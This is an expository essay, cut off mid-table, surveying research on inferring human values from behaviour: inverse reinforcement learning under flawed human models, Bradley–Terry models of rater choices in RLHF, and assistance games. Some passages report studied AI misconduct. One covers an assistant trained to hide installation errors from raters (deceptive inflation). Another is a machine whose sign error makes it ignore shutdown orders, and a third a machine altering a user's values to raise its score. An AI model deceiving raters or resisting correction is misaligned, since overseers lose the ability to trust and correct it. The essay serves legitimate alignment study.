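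Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks would have to match the particular actions that someone happened to record. They prove a much better result for models that satisfy a condition called *strong log-concavity*. For each action, the logarithm of its probability must curve downwards as θ changes, at a rate of at least c. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make her switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

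$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta - \theta^{*}\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D(\pi^{*}\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

where θ\* is the true θ, θ̂ is the inferred one, π\* is the person's policy and π̃ is the model's, both for the true reward. The squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

In Anna's case, a small misjudgement leads to a small error in the inferred values. Let θ, between −1 and 1, be how much better the motorway is for her. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, c is then about 0.2. Suppose the true value of θ is 1, but she underestimates the advantage by a fifth and drives as if it were 0.8. The modeller infers 0.8, so the squared error is 0.04. D is about 0.004, and the theorem's upper bound on the squared error is 0.042.

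If Anna has the journey times backwards, however, the modeller infers −1, which exactly reverses her values, and the squared error is 4. D is now about 0.46, and the theorem allows a squared error of up to 4.7, so it still holds. It guarantees only that small errors in the model have limited effects on the inferred values, and Anna's mistake makes this model's error large.

Hong and colleagues also derive limits on D for particular biases. For example, D is at most proportional to the difference between a person's discount factor and the assumed one. But this limit can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it is 500.

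In their simulations, the errors were much smaller. In three small gridworlds, the program had to infer the value of a goal from demonstrators who underestimated the chance of slipping or were too impatient. In the Lunar Lander game, it had to infer the landing pad's location from demonstrators who misjudged their engines or were still learning to play. In every case, the error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to D.

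Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players didn't allow properly for gravity, and often crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a nearly perfect player and mixed in more and more of the imitated human play. As the model came closer to how people played, the inferred location of the landing pad became more accurate.

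This is encouraging, but the researchers knew where the players were trying to land, and they improved the model by adding the behaviour it was meant to explain. D compares the model with the person at the person's *true* reward, so a modeller who doesn't know that reward can't calculate D or check that changing the model has reduced it. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the theorem when its conditions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without anyone noticing. They measured errors in θ instead of regret because in some environments even a small error in the reward can cause a large loss.

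### How both results can be true

Skalse and Abate find that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can ruin the inference, while Hong and colleagues find that the damage shrinks with the error. The results are compatible because they allow for different sets of possible rewards.

Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one θ fits the data best, and strong log-concavity rules out two different rewards that produce the same policy. If two such rewards existed, the condition would require the reward halfway between them to make every action more likely than they do, which is impossible because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1. By the same reasoning, rewards that are far apart must produce noticeably different policies, which is the property Skalse and Abate showed a model needs.

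Skalse and Abate's negative results depend on allowing every reward function, including those with huge rewards that cancel out. In the gridworlds, the only unknown was the value of the goal, so the inferred reward function could not include extra rewards of this kind. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their results. For example, if only one transition in the environment carries a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. But the modeller has to be sure that the restricted set includes the person's true reward function.

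Skalse and Abate also criticise measuring how far apart two rewards are by ordinary distance. By that measure, preferring a doughnut by 0.001 is close to preferring a salad by 0.001, even though the two preferences lead to opposite choices of lunch. Preferring a doughnut by 1 is far from preferring it by 1,000, though both lead to the same choice. They call strong log-concavity an opaque condition, and Hong and colleagues concede that it fails even in a simple navigation problem.

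Neither paper estimates how often real people come close to a worst case. Hong and colleagues' result seems more relevant to narrow tasks, where a modeller can list a few things someone might want. It is harder to rely on for ambitious value learning, where nobody knows how to write such a list.

### When mistakes are informative

If the error model is right, a biased person's values may be easier to infer than a rational person's. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases by changing one part of the equation for the best policy at a time. Some were impatient, some were too optimistic and some overestimated their control over events. A program had to work out which of 64 possible reward functions each person had.

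With enough data and the correct error model, the program learned more from biased people than from perfectly rational ones. This held for every type of bias except one based on prospect theory, in which people perceive gains and losses unevenly, though it depended on the strength of the bias. For example, a rational Carl who preferred doughnuts would take one every day, however slight his preference. If he makes Boltzmann errors, the program can also infer *how much* he prefers doughnuts from how often he takes one. In a driving simulation, a far-sighted driver behaved the same way whether or not she liked speed, while a short-sighted driver began to overtake only if she liked speed.

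But this works only if the program has the right model of the kind of mistakes people make. When it modelled systematic biases as random noise, its estimates were sometimes worse than its prior. If all 64 rewards start out equally likely, the prior gives the true one a probability of about 1.6 percent. A program that assigns high probability to the wrong rewards may give the true one far less, as Alice's observer did by the sixth day.

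Chan and colleagues also found evidence that a program that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong parameters could still infer rewards better than one that assumed only noise. This suggests that approximate models of bias can be useful, but all the people in these tests were simulated, and each had a single bias that the researchers had chosen. They used simulations partly because they couldn't check a real person's reward function without already making assumptions about her biases.

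### Guarantees that assume less about mistakes

Another approach is to say how much people lose by their mistakes without saying what those mistakes are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give each demonstrator k a limit, ε_k, on how far she falls short of the best possible value. They then keep every reward function r that respects all the limits:

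$$V^{*}_{r} - V^{\pi_k}_{r} \;\le\; \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k$$

Each new demonstrator can only narrow the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards can come close to those that fit an ideal demonstrator, even if nobody in the group is nearly ideal, as long as the group's behaviour covers a wide enough range.

They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew about only one shortcut. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the value lost by the ideal route under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, the loss barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. A small language model trained with the new method preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 70 percent of the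 time on average, compared with 32 percent for the maximum-entropy method.

The limits require much less detail than a full error model, but to choose a useful one, the modeller still has to know roughly how badly a person is doing by their own standards. If Anna takes the back road 73 percent of the time, her average regret is 0.73 per trip if she wants speed and 0.27 if she loves trees. A limit of 0.5 rules out speed, which is wrong if she is in a hurry. A limit of 0.8 allows both, so the modeller can't tell which she wants.

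Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while monitoring performance. Their method also assumes that all the demonstrators share the same goal. In the grid, each demonstrator was ignorant of different things, so some knew what others didn't. Adding more drivers wouldn't help if they all had the same journey times backwards.

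Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a program that chooses the environments in which it watches the demonstrator. Their main results assume that she follows a known model exactly, but they also consider what happens if she doesn't. In that case, the program's regret in any of the available environments is, up to constant factors, at most

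$$\text{a term that shrinks with more data} \;+\; \varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$$

where ε_mis is the most value that the demonstrator herself loses in any of those environments. No number of demonstrations removes the second term.

This guarantee relies on the strong assumption that, in every environment, she behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone with the same slightly different reward. This covers a demonstrator who is a little confused about the task, or a little more random than the program assumes. But with the settings in Villin and colleagues' experiments, the two rewards can be at most about 0.000005 apart, on a scale where a reward can have a length of 1. The method may tolerate more in practice, since this limit comes from a worst-case argument.

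Anna's mistake is far outside that range, because she drives as if her reward were reversed. Even for a demonstrator who satisfies the assumption, the guarantee is only that the program will eventually do about as well as she does, not that it will correct her mistakes.

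## Adding assumptions and looking inside the decision process

When a colleague puts salt in her coffee and pulls a face, people conclude that she made a mistake. They routinely separate each other's aims from their mistakes in this way, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann had to explain how this is possible, because their theorem applies to human observers as well as to machines. Behaviour and a preference for simple explanations don't determine which actions were mistakes. So people must be relying on something else, and they could hardly agree so often unless it was much the same for all of them.

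Armstrong and Mindermann call these shared premises *normative assumptions*. They are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and nobody could have learned them from observation alone. A child hears adults call things mistakes, but she can't learn from the words until she treats them as information rather than just more noises. The inference seems right, but it shows only that people share these assumptions, not that the assumptions are true, since observers who start from the same false premise will also agree.

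Psychologists have studied one likely candidate for such an assumption. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger write in *Beyond rationality* that people assume from infancy that others act efficiently, so a detour suggests an obstacle or a second errand. But people often move inefficiently, depending on their mood and habits. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger therefore hypothesise that we expect each person to be efficient by her own usual standard, so a detour would be weaker evidence of an obstacle or errand if she always wanders.

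In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) suggests giving a machine some assumptions as labelled examples. It could learn that anchoring is a bias in a particular scenario, that people are at least weakly rational, and that they often fail to consider options they have never seen. Elsewhere he says that preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs.

### What one assumption rules out

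Suppose Carl takes the doughnut on Monday and is sorry afterwards, then takes the salad on Tuesday and isn't. A modeller might assume that when someone is sorry about a choice, the alternative was better by his own values. (This is regret in the everyday sense, not the lost value that the term has meant so far.) She could also assume that a choice he isn't sorry about was at least as good as the alternative. Here is how five accounts of Carl fare:

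| Account of Carl | Was Monday's doughnut worse than the salad? | Was Tuesday's salad at least as good as the doughnut? |
|---|---|---|
| He wants salad but sometimes gives in to temptation | Yes | Yes |
| He wants nothing | No | Yes |
| He wants to do exactly what he does | No | Yes |
| He wants to do anything except what he does | Yes | No |
| He wants salad and financial ruin, but his wants never affect what he does | Yes | Yes |

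The assumption about being sorry rules out two of the degenerate accounts, and the assumption about not being sorry rules out the third. But both assumptions still allow the account in which the man wants financial ruin, because the modeller can pair the planner that ignores its reward function with any reward that ranks salad above doughnuts, however it ranks everything else. The assumptions also don't show how much Carl prefers the salad, which matters if it costs more.

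Feelings of regret can also be wrong. A driver who gets stuck behind an overturned lorry may be sorry that she took the motorway, even though it was the best choice given what she knew. A machine would also need another assumption to tell from Carl's words or face that he is sorry.

Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which a machine can learn the general difference between a preference and a bias from a few labelled examples. In his pessimistic scenario, the categories are too tangled for that. Anchoring, for instance, looks more like a taste than like hindsight bias or racial prejudice, so labelling it as a bias might teach the machine little about other biases. The brain also reuses its parts, as when moral ideas about purity draw on disgust. A cleverer machine wouldn't solve this, because the difficulty would lie in the categories themselves.

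### A call at the poker table

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate a way forward with a hand of poker between Alice and Bob (not the procrastinator and the smoker). Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. This gives her a full house, which only the other two tens can beat. Bob holds two of the 45 cards she can't see, so if his hand is random, the chance that he has both tens is 1 in 990. But he has been playing very confidently, which suggests that he has them. Alice must call or fold, and either choice ends the hand.

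She may want to win the money. Or she may want Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win. For this one hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. What she does depends on both her aim and how she judges her chances:

| | She judges by the cards and expects to win | She judges by Bob's confidence and expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the money | Calls | Folds |
| She wants to lose to Bob | Folds | Calls |

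Alice calls. An observer can rule out two of the four combinations, but not either of her possible aims.

In ordinary life, we would find out what Alice wants by watching her longer, to see how she responds when Bob flirts with her or what she does if she sees his cards. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong accepts this but points out that such inferences already rely on our assumptions about people. The theorem allows for an Alice who wants Bob but behaves in every situation like someone who wants money. We dismiss this possibility because it doesn't fit our idea of a human being. Armstrong concludes that learning values is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because a machine could borrow the assumptions people already use.

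The poker example also suggests a different kind of evidence, the program that Alice runs, if we could read it. The program might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above 50 percent, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below 50 percent. Both programs call, but most people would say that Alice wants money if she runs the first and Bob's affection if she runs the second. The impossibility theorem assumes that the policy is the only evidence, so it doesn't rule out using the program to tell these motives apart.

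*Figuring out what Alice wants part II* combines the two estimates:

$$P_{\text{win}} = a\,h_1(\text{cards}) + (1-a)\,h_2(\text{Bob's behaviour})$$

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight Alice gives to the cards. Suppose h₁ is 0.999 and h₂ is 0.2. She calls when a is above about 0.38 if she wants money, and when it is below that if she wants to lose. Someone who could read a and the direction of the comparison in her program would apparently know her aim.

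But this assumes that h₂ is an estimate of her chance of winning. The program contains only a number that depends on how confident Bob looks. If Alice thinks Bob is a habitual bluffer, the number we took as a sign of a strong hand is a sign of a weak one to her. With exactly the same program, she would then be folding in order to lose when Bob looks confident.

More detail about the program can make one interpretation more plausible. The variable h₂ looks like a prediction if it changes in the right direction whenever Bob reveals his cards, or if it rises when Alice's own cards are better. But learning in the right direction can't be the whole test. The same essay imagines Alice playing Codenames, a game in which a partner gives a one-word clue to a word on the table. Bob says "aquatic", meaning "dolphin", and Alice picks "New York" because her map of his associations is bad. Every round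 makes the map less accurate. If it belongs to a larger model that she uses whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him, it's more natural to say that she is trying to understand him and failing than to call it a good map of what he *doesn't* mean and conclude that she wants to lose.

### A perfect brain model without labels

Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of access to an agent. *Black-box* access reveals what the agent does in every situation, as Christiano's lookup table does. *White-box* access also reveals the algorithm that produces the behaviour. *Structured white-box* access adds labels for the algorithm's parts, such as beliefs, preferences, or the part that selects actions.

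Many algorithms can produce the same behaviour, since one can always add steps that do nothing. Armstrong thinks simplicity works well for choosing among these algorithms, but not for choosing how to label their parts. Suppose a diagram of someone's brain shows two modules that feed into a third, which selects her actions. We could label the first "beliefs" and the second "preferences", or swap the labels, without changing any of the connections. We could also redraw the boundaries so that the first two modules only pass information along and the third does everything else. This is nearly the planner that ignores its reward function, and it is simpler than a sensible diagram because nobody has to specify where the real boundaries are.

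In a comment on *Learning human preferences*, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would help, and guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless it came with a function from brain states to beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong's three kinds of access imply the same answer, because a perfect model gives white-box access without the labels. The modellers in the canteen could both study it and still disagree about whether the smell of a doughnut misleads Carl. There may not even be a separate part to label, if "what Carl wants" is a summary that observers compute from many parts at once. The neural networks that learned a planner from demonstrations did have a part designed to hold rewards, but without a near-optimal start, the numbers in it were useless as rewards.

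Still, with a model of the brain, a much smaller normative assumption could be enough. Armstrong proposes that people mentally model situations and judge some outcomes better than others. The normative assumption is that these judgments, suitably combined, are the person's preferences. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes the later version of this plan, which sorts these judgments, called partial preferences, by level and combines them into a single utility function.

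A critic of the plan replied that someone would have to decide whose marks they are. If Anna imagines how much her brother would enjoy a motorbike, her brain contains a mark in favour of motorbikes that isn't hers. The critic also expected most neuroscientists to say that they couldn't do this within ten years, and saw no reason why finding people's assumptions should be easier than finding their preferences. Armstrong agreed that it was no easier, but didn't think either was insoluble. (The critic nevertheless called it the approach to value learning that seemed most promising.)

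### The preference stance

Armstrong draws on this in *preferences as an instinctive stance* to argue that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation we choose for a purpose, not a fact about the world. Dennett's *intentional stance* is a method of predicting what something will do by working out what a rational agent in its position ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. This works well for a program that plays Go, but physics works better for planets. Armstrong's *preference stance* also treats something as having preferences, but it allows for the thing pursuing them badly, and its purpose is to find out what would satisfy them.

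Making assumptions about what other people value rarely feels like a choice. Armstrong thinks this is because we model others on ourselves, so we judge what they want and predict what they will do at the same time. We therefore take their wants to be part of why our predictions work.

One objection is that preferences help with prediction. When two hockey teams change ends, anyone who knows that each team wants to score can predict that the players will start attacking in the other direction. Someone who believes that each team wants to avoid scoring and does the opposite of what it wants would make the same prediction. The example shows that goals are useful in a theory of hockey, but not that prediction can determine whether the teams want to score or to avoid scoring.

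A commenter called Veedrac made a deeper objection. He argued that he does in fact prefer a happy life to one of agony, even if many reward functions would fit his behaviour. He compared this to temperature. Some things are hotter than others whether higher numbers on the scale mean hotter or colder, though a machine that maximises the number may freeze everything if they mean colder. Armstrong denied that a generic outside observer would find any specific preferences in us, and said it was enough that we find them in ourselves.

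The theorem is consistent with both views, since Veedrac could have preferences that his behaviour can't reveal. If he is right, a sufficiently good theory of the mind might make it possible to identify pleasure and suffering directly and distinguish one from the other. That would rule out the interpretation that he wants agony. It might not help with Bob the smoker, who enjoys cigarettes and may also wish he had never started, because someone would still have to decide how much his enjoyment counts.

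### Choosing the goal that a person pursues best

Perhaps a machine could avoid labelling by looking for the goal that someone's behaviour serves most effectively. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) adapt the maximum-entropy model from IRL to measure how strongly a system pursues a given utility function, or any in a set of them. A utility function, like a reward function, scores outcomes. Roughly, they measure how much better one can predict a system by supposing that it has the goal. Their main concern is harm from AI systems with goals.

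For Carl, a calculation of this kind favours the hypothesis that he likes doughnuts. Guessing at random gives each of his choices a probability of one half. A Boltzmann model of a man who likes doughnuts can give doughnuts a probability of 80 percent, which improves the prediction by about 0.28 bits per lunch. A model of a man who likes salad can't improve on random guessing unless β may be negative, in which case it predicts exactly as well as the doughnut model. So the method either assumes that Carl mostly does what he wants or can't tell which food he prefers.

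Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has a more ambitious proposal that uses such a measure to infer what a machine's user wants. For a policy π and a utility function U, the measure is

$$g(U) = -\log_2 \Pr\nolimits_{\pi'}\big[\,U(\pi') \ge U(\pi)\,\big]$$

where π′ is a policy drawn at random. If only one random policy in 1,024 would serve U as well as the person does, g is 10. The machine then favours the utility function with the highest g(U) − K(U), so a complicated goal must earn its extra length by making the person look more effective.

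This does deal with the degenerate pairs. Suppose Anna's behaviour takes a million bits to describe, and a sensible goal takes 10,000. Suppose also that simpler policies are more likely in the random draw, and that the simplest policy that serves the sensible goal as well as hers takes 900,000 bits. Then, roughly:

| Supposed goal | g | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensible goal | 900,000 | 10,000 | 890,000 |
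| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doing exactly what she does | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Doing anything else | 0 | 1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |
| The opposite of the sensible goal | 0 | 10,000 | −10,000 |

Armstrong and Mindermann's simplicity prior compared pairs by their total length, and a degenerate pair is about as short as any. Kosoy's measure gives a higher score the more the complexity of the behaviour exceeds that of the goal. This works only if a policy's complexity includes its computing time, as in one version of her measure. Otherwise, a short program could pursue any goal in a finite environment by trying every policy and keeping the best, and the difference in complexity would disappear.

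The choice of random policies matters just as much. One reader of the proposal considered the case where every sequence of actions is equally likely. Over ten million yes-or-no choices, the chance of matching Anna exactly would be one in 2 to the power of ten million. "Doing exactly what she does" would then have a g of ten million, the highest possible, and take only a million bits to describe, so it would score nine million. This would bring back the degenerate account on which she never makes a mistake.

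Even with a better choice of random policies, the measure relies on the assumption that people are good at getting what they want. Anna chose the back road on 73 of 100 mornings. If she loves trees, a driver who tossed a coin each morning would have about a 1 in 430,000 chance of doing at least as well as she did, so g is about 19. If she wants speed, the coin would almost always do at least as well, so g is about 0. The measure therefore points to a love of trees even if she is in a hurry and wrongly believes the back road is faster. Skilful behaviour can also be misleading. After twenty years of smoking, Bob may be better at keeping himself supplied with cigarettes than at anything else.

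Kosoy doesn't require people to be perfectly rational. She suspects that the utility function becomes somewhat ambiguous for imperfect agents, and that a machine could settle the ambiguity arbitrarily or by being cautious. In an earlier discussion, Christiano doubted that finding the goal someone serves most effectively would give the right answer, and asked what goal this method would assign to a committee. Kosoy showed that if the members cooperate efficiently, their decisions maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Christiano replied that hardly any real committee has reached such an efficient compromise. The same objection could apply to a person who keeps changing her mind.

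Her proposal also counts only what the user did before the machine existed, so that the machine can't gain by changing what the user wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show why some such rule is necessary. Suppose Carl would get 60 points out of 100 if the machine left him alone. The machine could instead make him care only about wearing a hat, while he otherwise carries on from habit. He would then score 100 by his new values and 59.8 by his old ones. If the machine assigns even a 1 percent probability to the new values being his real ones, changing him has an expected score of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 59.8, or about 60.2, so it will change him. Kosoy's rule prevents this by using only Carl's earlier behavior as evidence of what he wants. This is a normative assumption, because the changed Carl pursues his values just as consistently.

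## Asking people, and using machines that know how people judge

However long a machine watches Anna drive, it can't tell whether she takes the back road for the trees or because she wrongly thinks it's quicker than the motorway, but it can ask her in ten seconds. If she says it's quicker, the machine can check the real journey times, conclude that she wants speed and take the motorway from then on. It may seem odd to infer people's mistakes from their behaviour if they can say what they want and where they went wrong.

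But an answer is also behaviour, and a planner that ignores its reward function produces Anna's words as easily as her driving. To learn from the answer, the machine needs to know how likely she would be to give it under each hypothesis:

$$P(R\mid \text{answer})\;\propto\;P(R)\,P(\text{answer}\mid \text{question},R)$$

Suppose 90 percent of drivers who want speed would say "it's quicker", and so would 10 percent of those who love trees, perhaps because they don't want to tell their boss they were looking at trees. If the two motives were equally likely before the driver answered, her answer raises the probability that she wants speed to 90 percent. If tree lovers gave this answer as often as drivers who want speed, the probability would stay at 50 percent. The last factor in the formula accounts for this by modeling the errors in what people say.

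This error model is fairly safe for Anna, because her mistake about roads doesn't stop her from knowing that she is in a hurry. Bob the smoker is a harder case, because if he is in denial, he will deny it when asked. Carl may say "salad" the evening before and "doughnut" at the counter. Questions work best when the person's mistake doesn't also affect their answers.

### Choosing between two answers

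AI companies already rely on an error model for people's answers when they train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices, a program trains a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each response a score, r. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly. The *Bradley–Terry formula*, published in 1952, connects the scores to the rater's choices:

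$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)}+e^{\beta r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The symbol ≻ means that the rater prefers the first response. The formula is the Boltzmann model for someone with two available actions, choosing A and choosing B, and T-REX used it to learn from rankings. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a proof that if raters behave this way and see everything that matters, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every possible course of events, up to a constant, and therefore the best policy.

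Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that modellers usually treat β as a constant, which assumes that every rater is equally reliable on every question. The formula also leaves out errors that consistently favour one kind of answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common ones: raters tend to find longer answers more helpful, and they may prefer a fluent but wrong answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's condition changes as she works and distorts her labels. It proposes a way to audit for this effect but doesn't measure it.

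Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 1, but the extra length adds 1.5 to the long answer's appeal. With β = 1, raters choose the long answer 62 percent of the time, and the reward model learns that it is better by 0.5. Hiring more raters makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. The language model then learns to write long answers because they score well. As with Carl's doughnuts, the comparisons can't show whether length had fooled the raters or they wanted the detail. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that an answer one user prefers for its detail may strike another as too long.

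### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also make mistakes because they don't see what the machine did. Lang and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that installs software on someone's computer. The rater sees only a log, and the assistant can run a command in a way that keeps error messages out of the log.

Suppose leaving the computer alone is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, and a failed installation with the error hidden is worth −10, since nobody will know to fix it. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden failure and a 90 percent chance that the assistant didn't try. She values the empty log at −1 on average, so she prefers it to the visible error. Training on her choices therefore teaches the assistant to hide its errors. The rater needn't have reasoned badly, because 10 percent may have been a sensible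 estimate before the assistant learned to hide errors.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the assistant gains approval by making the rater overestimate its work more than she would if it behaved as well as possible. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which the assistant gives up real value to keep the rater from underestimating its work. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next. They prove that when events fully determine the observations, a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't must show at least one of these faults, compared with a truly best policy that the raters' feedback would not have selected.

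A designer could try to correct for this by modelling the rater's beliefs. She would replace each score in the Bradley–Terry formula with the average score of everything the rater thinks may have happened. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four versions of the installation task. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

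Even a perfect model of the rater can leave the reward undetermined. Suppose she sees only the installation log, and a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. If she thinks the two possibilities equally likely and values the log at 6, then each may be worth 6, or success with the messages off may be worth 100 and success with them on −88. Her feedback would be the same under either set of values, but a machine that inferred the second set would switch the messages off every time. Where no such ambiguity remains, Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough error in the beliefs attributed to the rater causes only a small error in the inferred values.

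Nobody can write down everything a real rater believes about a long series of events. In a later paper, Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suppose instead that people think in terms of a limited number of features, such as whether a robot hand is holding a ball. Let λ(ω) be how far feature ω is really present, ε(ω) how far the rater believes it is present, and R(ω) how much she values it. Then

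$$\text{true value}=\sum_{\omega}\lambda(\omega)\,R(\omega),\qquad \text{rater's score}=\sum_{\omega}\varepsilon(\omega)\,R(\omega)$$

In an early experiment that Lang and Forré cite, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A machine with a model of the raters' beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping, and would learn to grasp.

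Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to know ε exactly. They prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows, and if the feedback still determines the values within it. A broader model is more likely to meet the first condition but less likely to meet the second, because it leaves more room for ambiguity. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI systems, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

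### How steady raters are

The simplest check on raters is to ask them the same thing twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such repeats in two datasets of human ratings on a 100-point scale. In one, PRISM, the same person's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of 683 pairs. One rater typed "Hello" on three occasions, received a polite greeting each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

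In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing in different words, the ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of cases. One participant gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also judged the requests less harmful, by 13 points on average, so their inconsistency doesn't simply average out as random inconsistency would. For 18.6 percent of the requests, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. Age, politics and the other traits the researchers examined hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a company couldn't easily screen out such raters in advance.

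It is less clear that the consistent raters were right. Someone who gives nearly every request a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may account for part of the link. Raters can also be consistently wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test, even if the researchers meant something else. Anna would also pass, because she would call the back road quicker every time. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would make the trained models better.

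Their more radical claim is that some ratings don't express a preference at all. They classified 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. In 25 of them, like the one with the greeting, they judged that the rater had no view to report. In 14 others, the rater seemed to have decided on the spot, based on whichever consideration came to mind. These were the researchers' own judgments about cases they had picked for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

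The claim still matters for IRL, which assumes that a reward function exists and that errors obscure it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that models with parameters for each rater and each question are available. They object that these models treat every rating as a true preference plus some distortion, even if the rater has no preference.

### Machines that ask

In the methods described so far, the person answers and the machine learns afterwards. In an *assistance game*, they act together, and the machine can decide when to ask. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines such a game, in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the state, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ is the set of numbers that describe what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, and the robot starts with a probability for each possible value. Because they share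 the reward, the robot has a reason to learn more about θ and the human has a reason to teach it.

Suppose a household robot is considering throwing out Carl's doughnuts. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that he is merely tempted by them, in which case this would be worth 10 to him, and a 40 percent chance that he loves them, in which case it would be worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot asks first and does as he says, and his answer is right with probability q, the average value is

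$$0.6\times 10\,q-0.4\times 10\,(1-q)=10q-4$$

With q = 0.9 this comes to 5, so the robot should ask. The approach is appealing because a robot that is uncertain about what someone wants will defer to her without needing a special rule.

But the calculation depends on q. Suppose Carl can smell the doughnuts when the robot asks, and says "keep them" whether he loves them or is only tempted. His answer is then no evidence of which is true. The robot still assumes he is right 90 percent of the time, so it lowers its estimate that he is tempted from 60 to 14 percent. If he says the same on two more days and the robot treats each answer as fresh evidence, the estimate falls to 0.2 percent. By then the robot calculates that asking again isn't worthwhile, and it may start buying him doughnuts.

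The robot could also be uncertain about Carl's reliability. His replies would then fit equally well whether he loves doughnuts or is answering under temptation. However often the robot asked, its choice between these explanations would depend on its initial probabilities.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how uncertainty can fail even when the human gives perfect instructions. In his example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. One time in ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the machine believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It then prefers the risky action at either value of θ, so nothing the human says can change its choice, including an order to shut down. In 5 percent of cases the error causes a loss of 50, an average loss of 2.5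 in a game where nobody can gain more than 2.

The error Carey studies is in the reward function, not in the model of the human, but he says that a wrong prior would cause the same trouble. More generally, he argues that a machine is open to correction only about things it is uncertain of, and that no designer can make it uncertain of everything that might matter. He recommends a shutdown mechanism that works even if the rest of the program is wrong.

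How much the robot's model of the human matters depends on how the human behaves. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a simulated human and robot had to prepare a recipe that only the human knew. When the human chose her actions to reveal the recipe, and the robot expected this, they succeeded every time. When she acted with some random error and didn't try to teach, a robot that wrongly expected a flawless teacher succeeded 36 percent of the time. A robot with the right model of her succeeded only 48 percent of the time, because her actions revealed too little about the recipe.

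For years, researchers studied assistance games with only a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, moved to the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. They needed a simulated human to train the assistant with, and compared eight. Here are four of them, next to real people:

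| Simulated human | Error in predicting people's moves (lower is better) | Share of the house built alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
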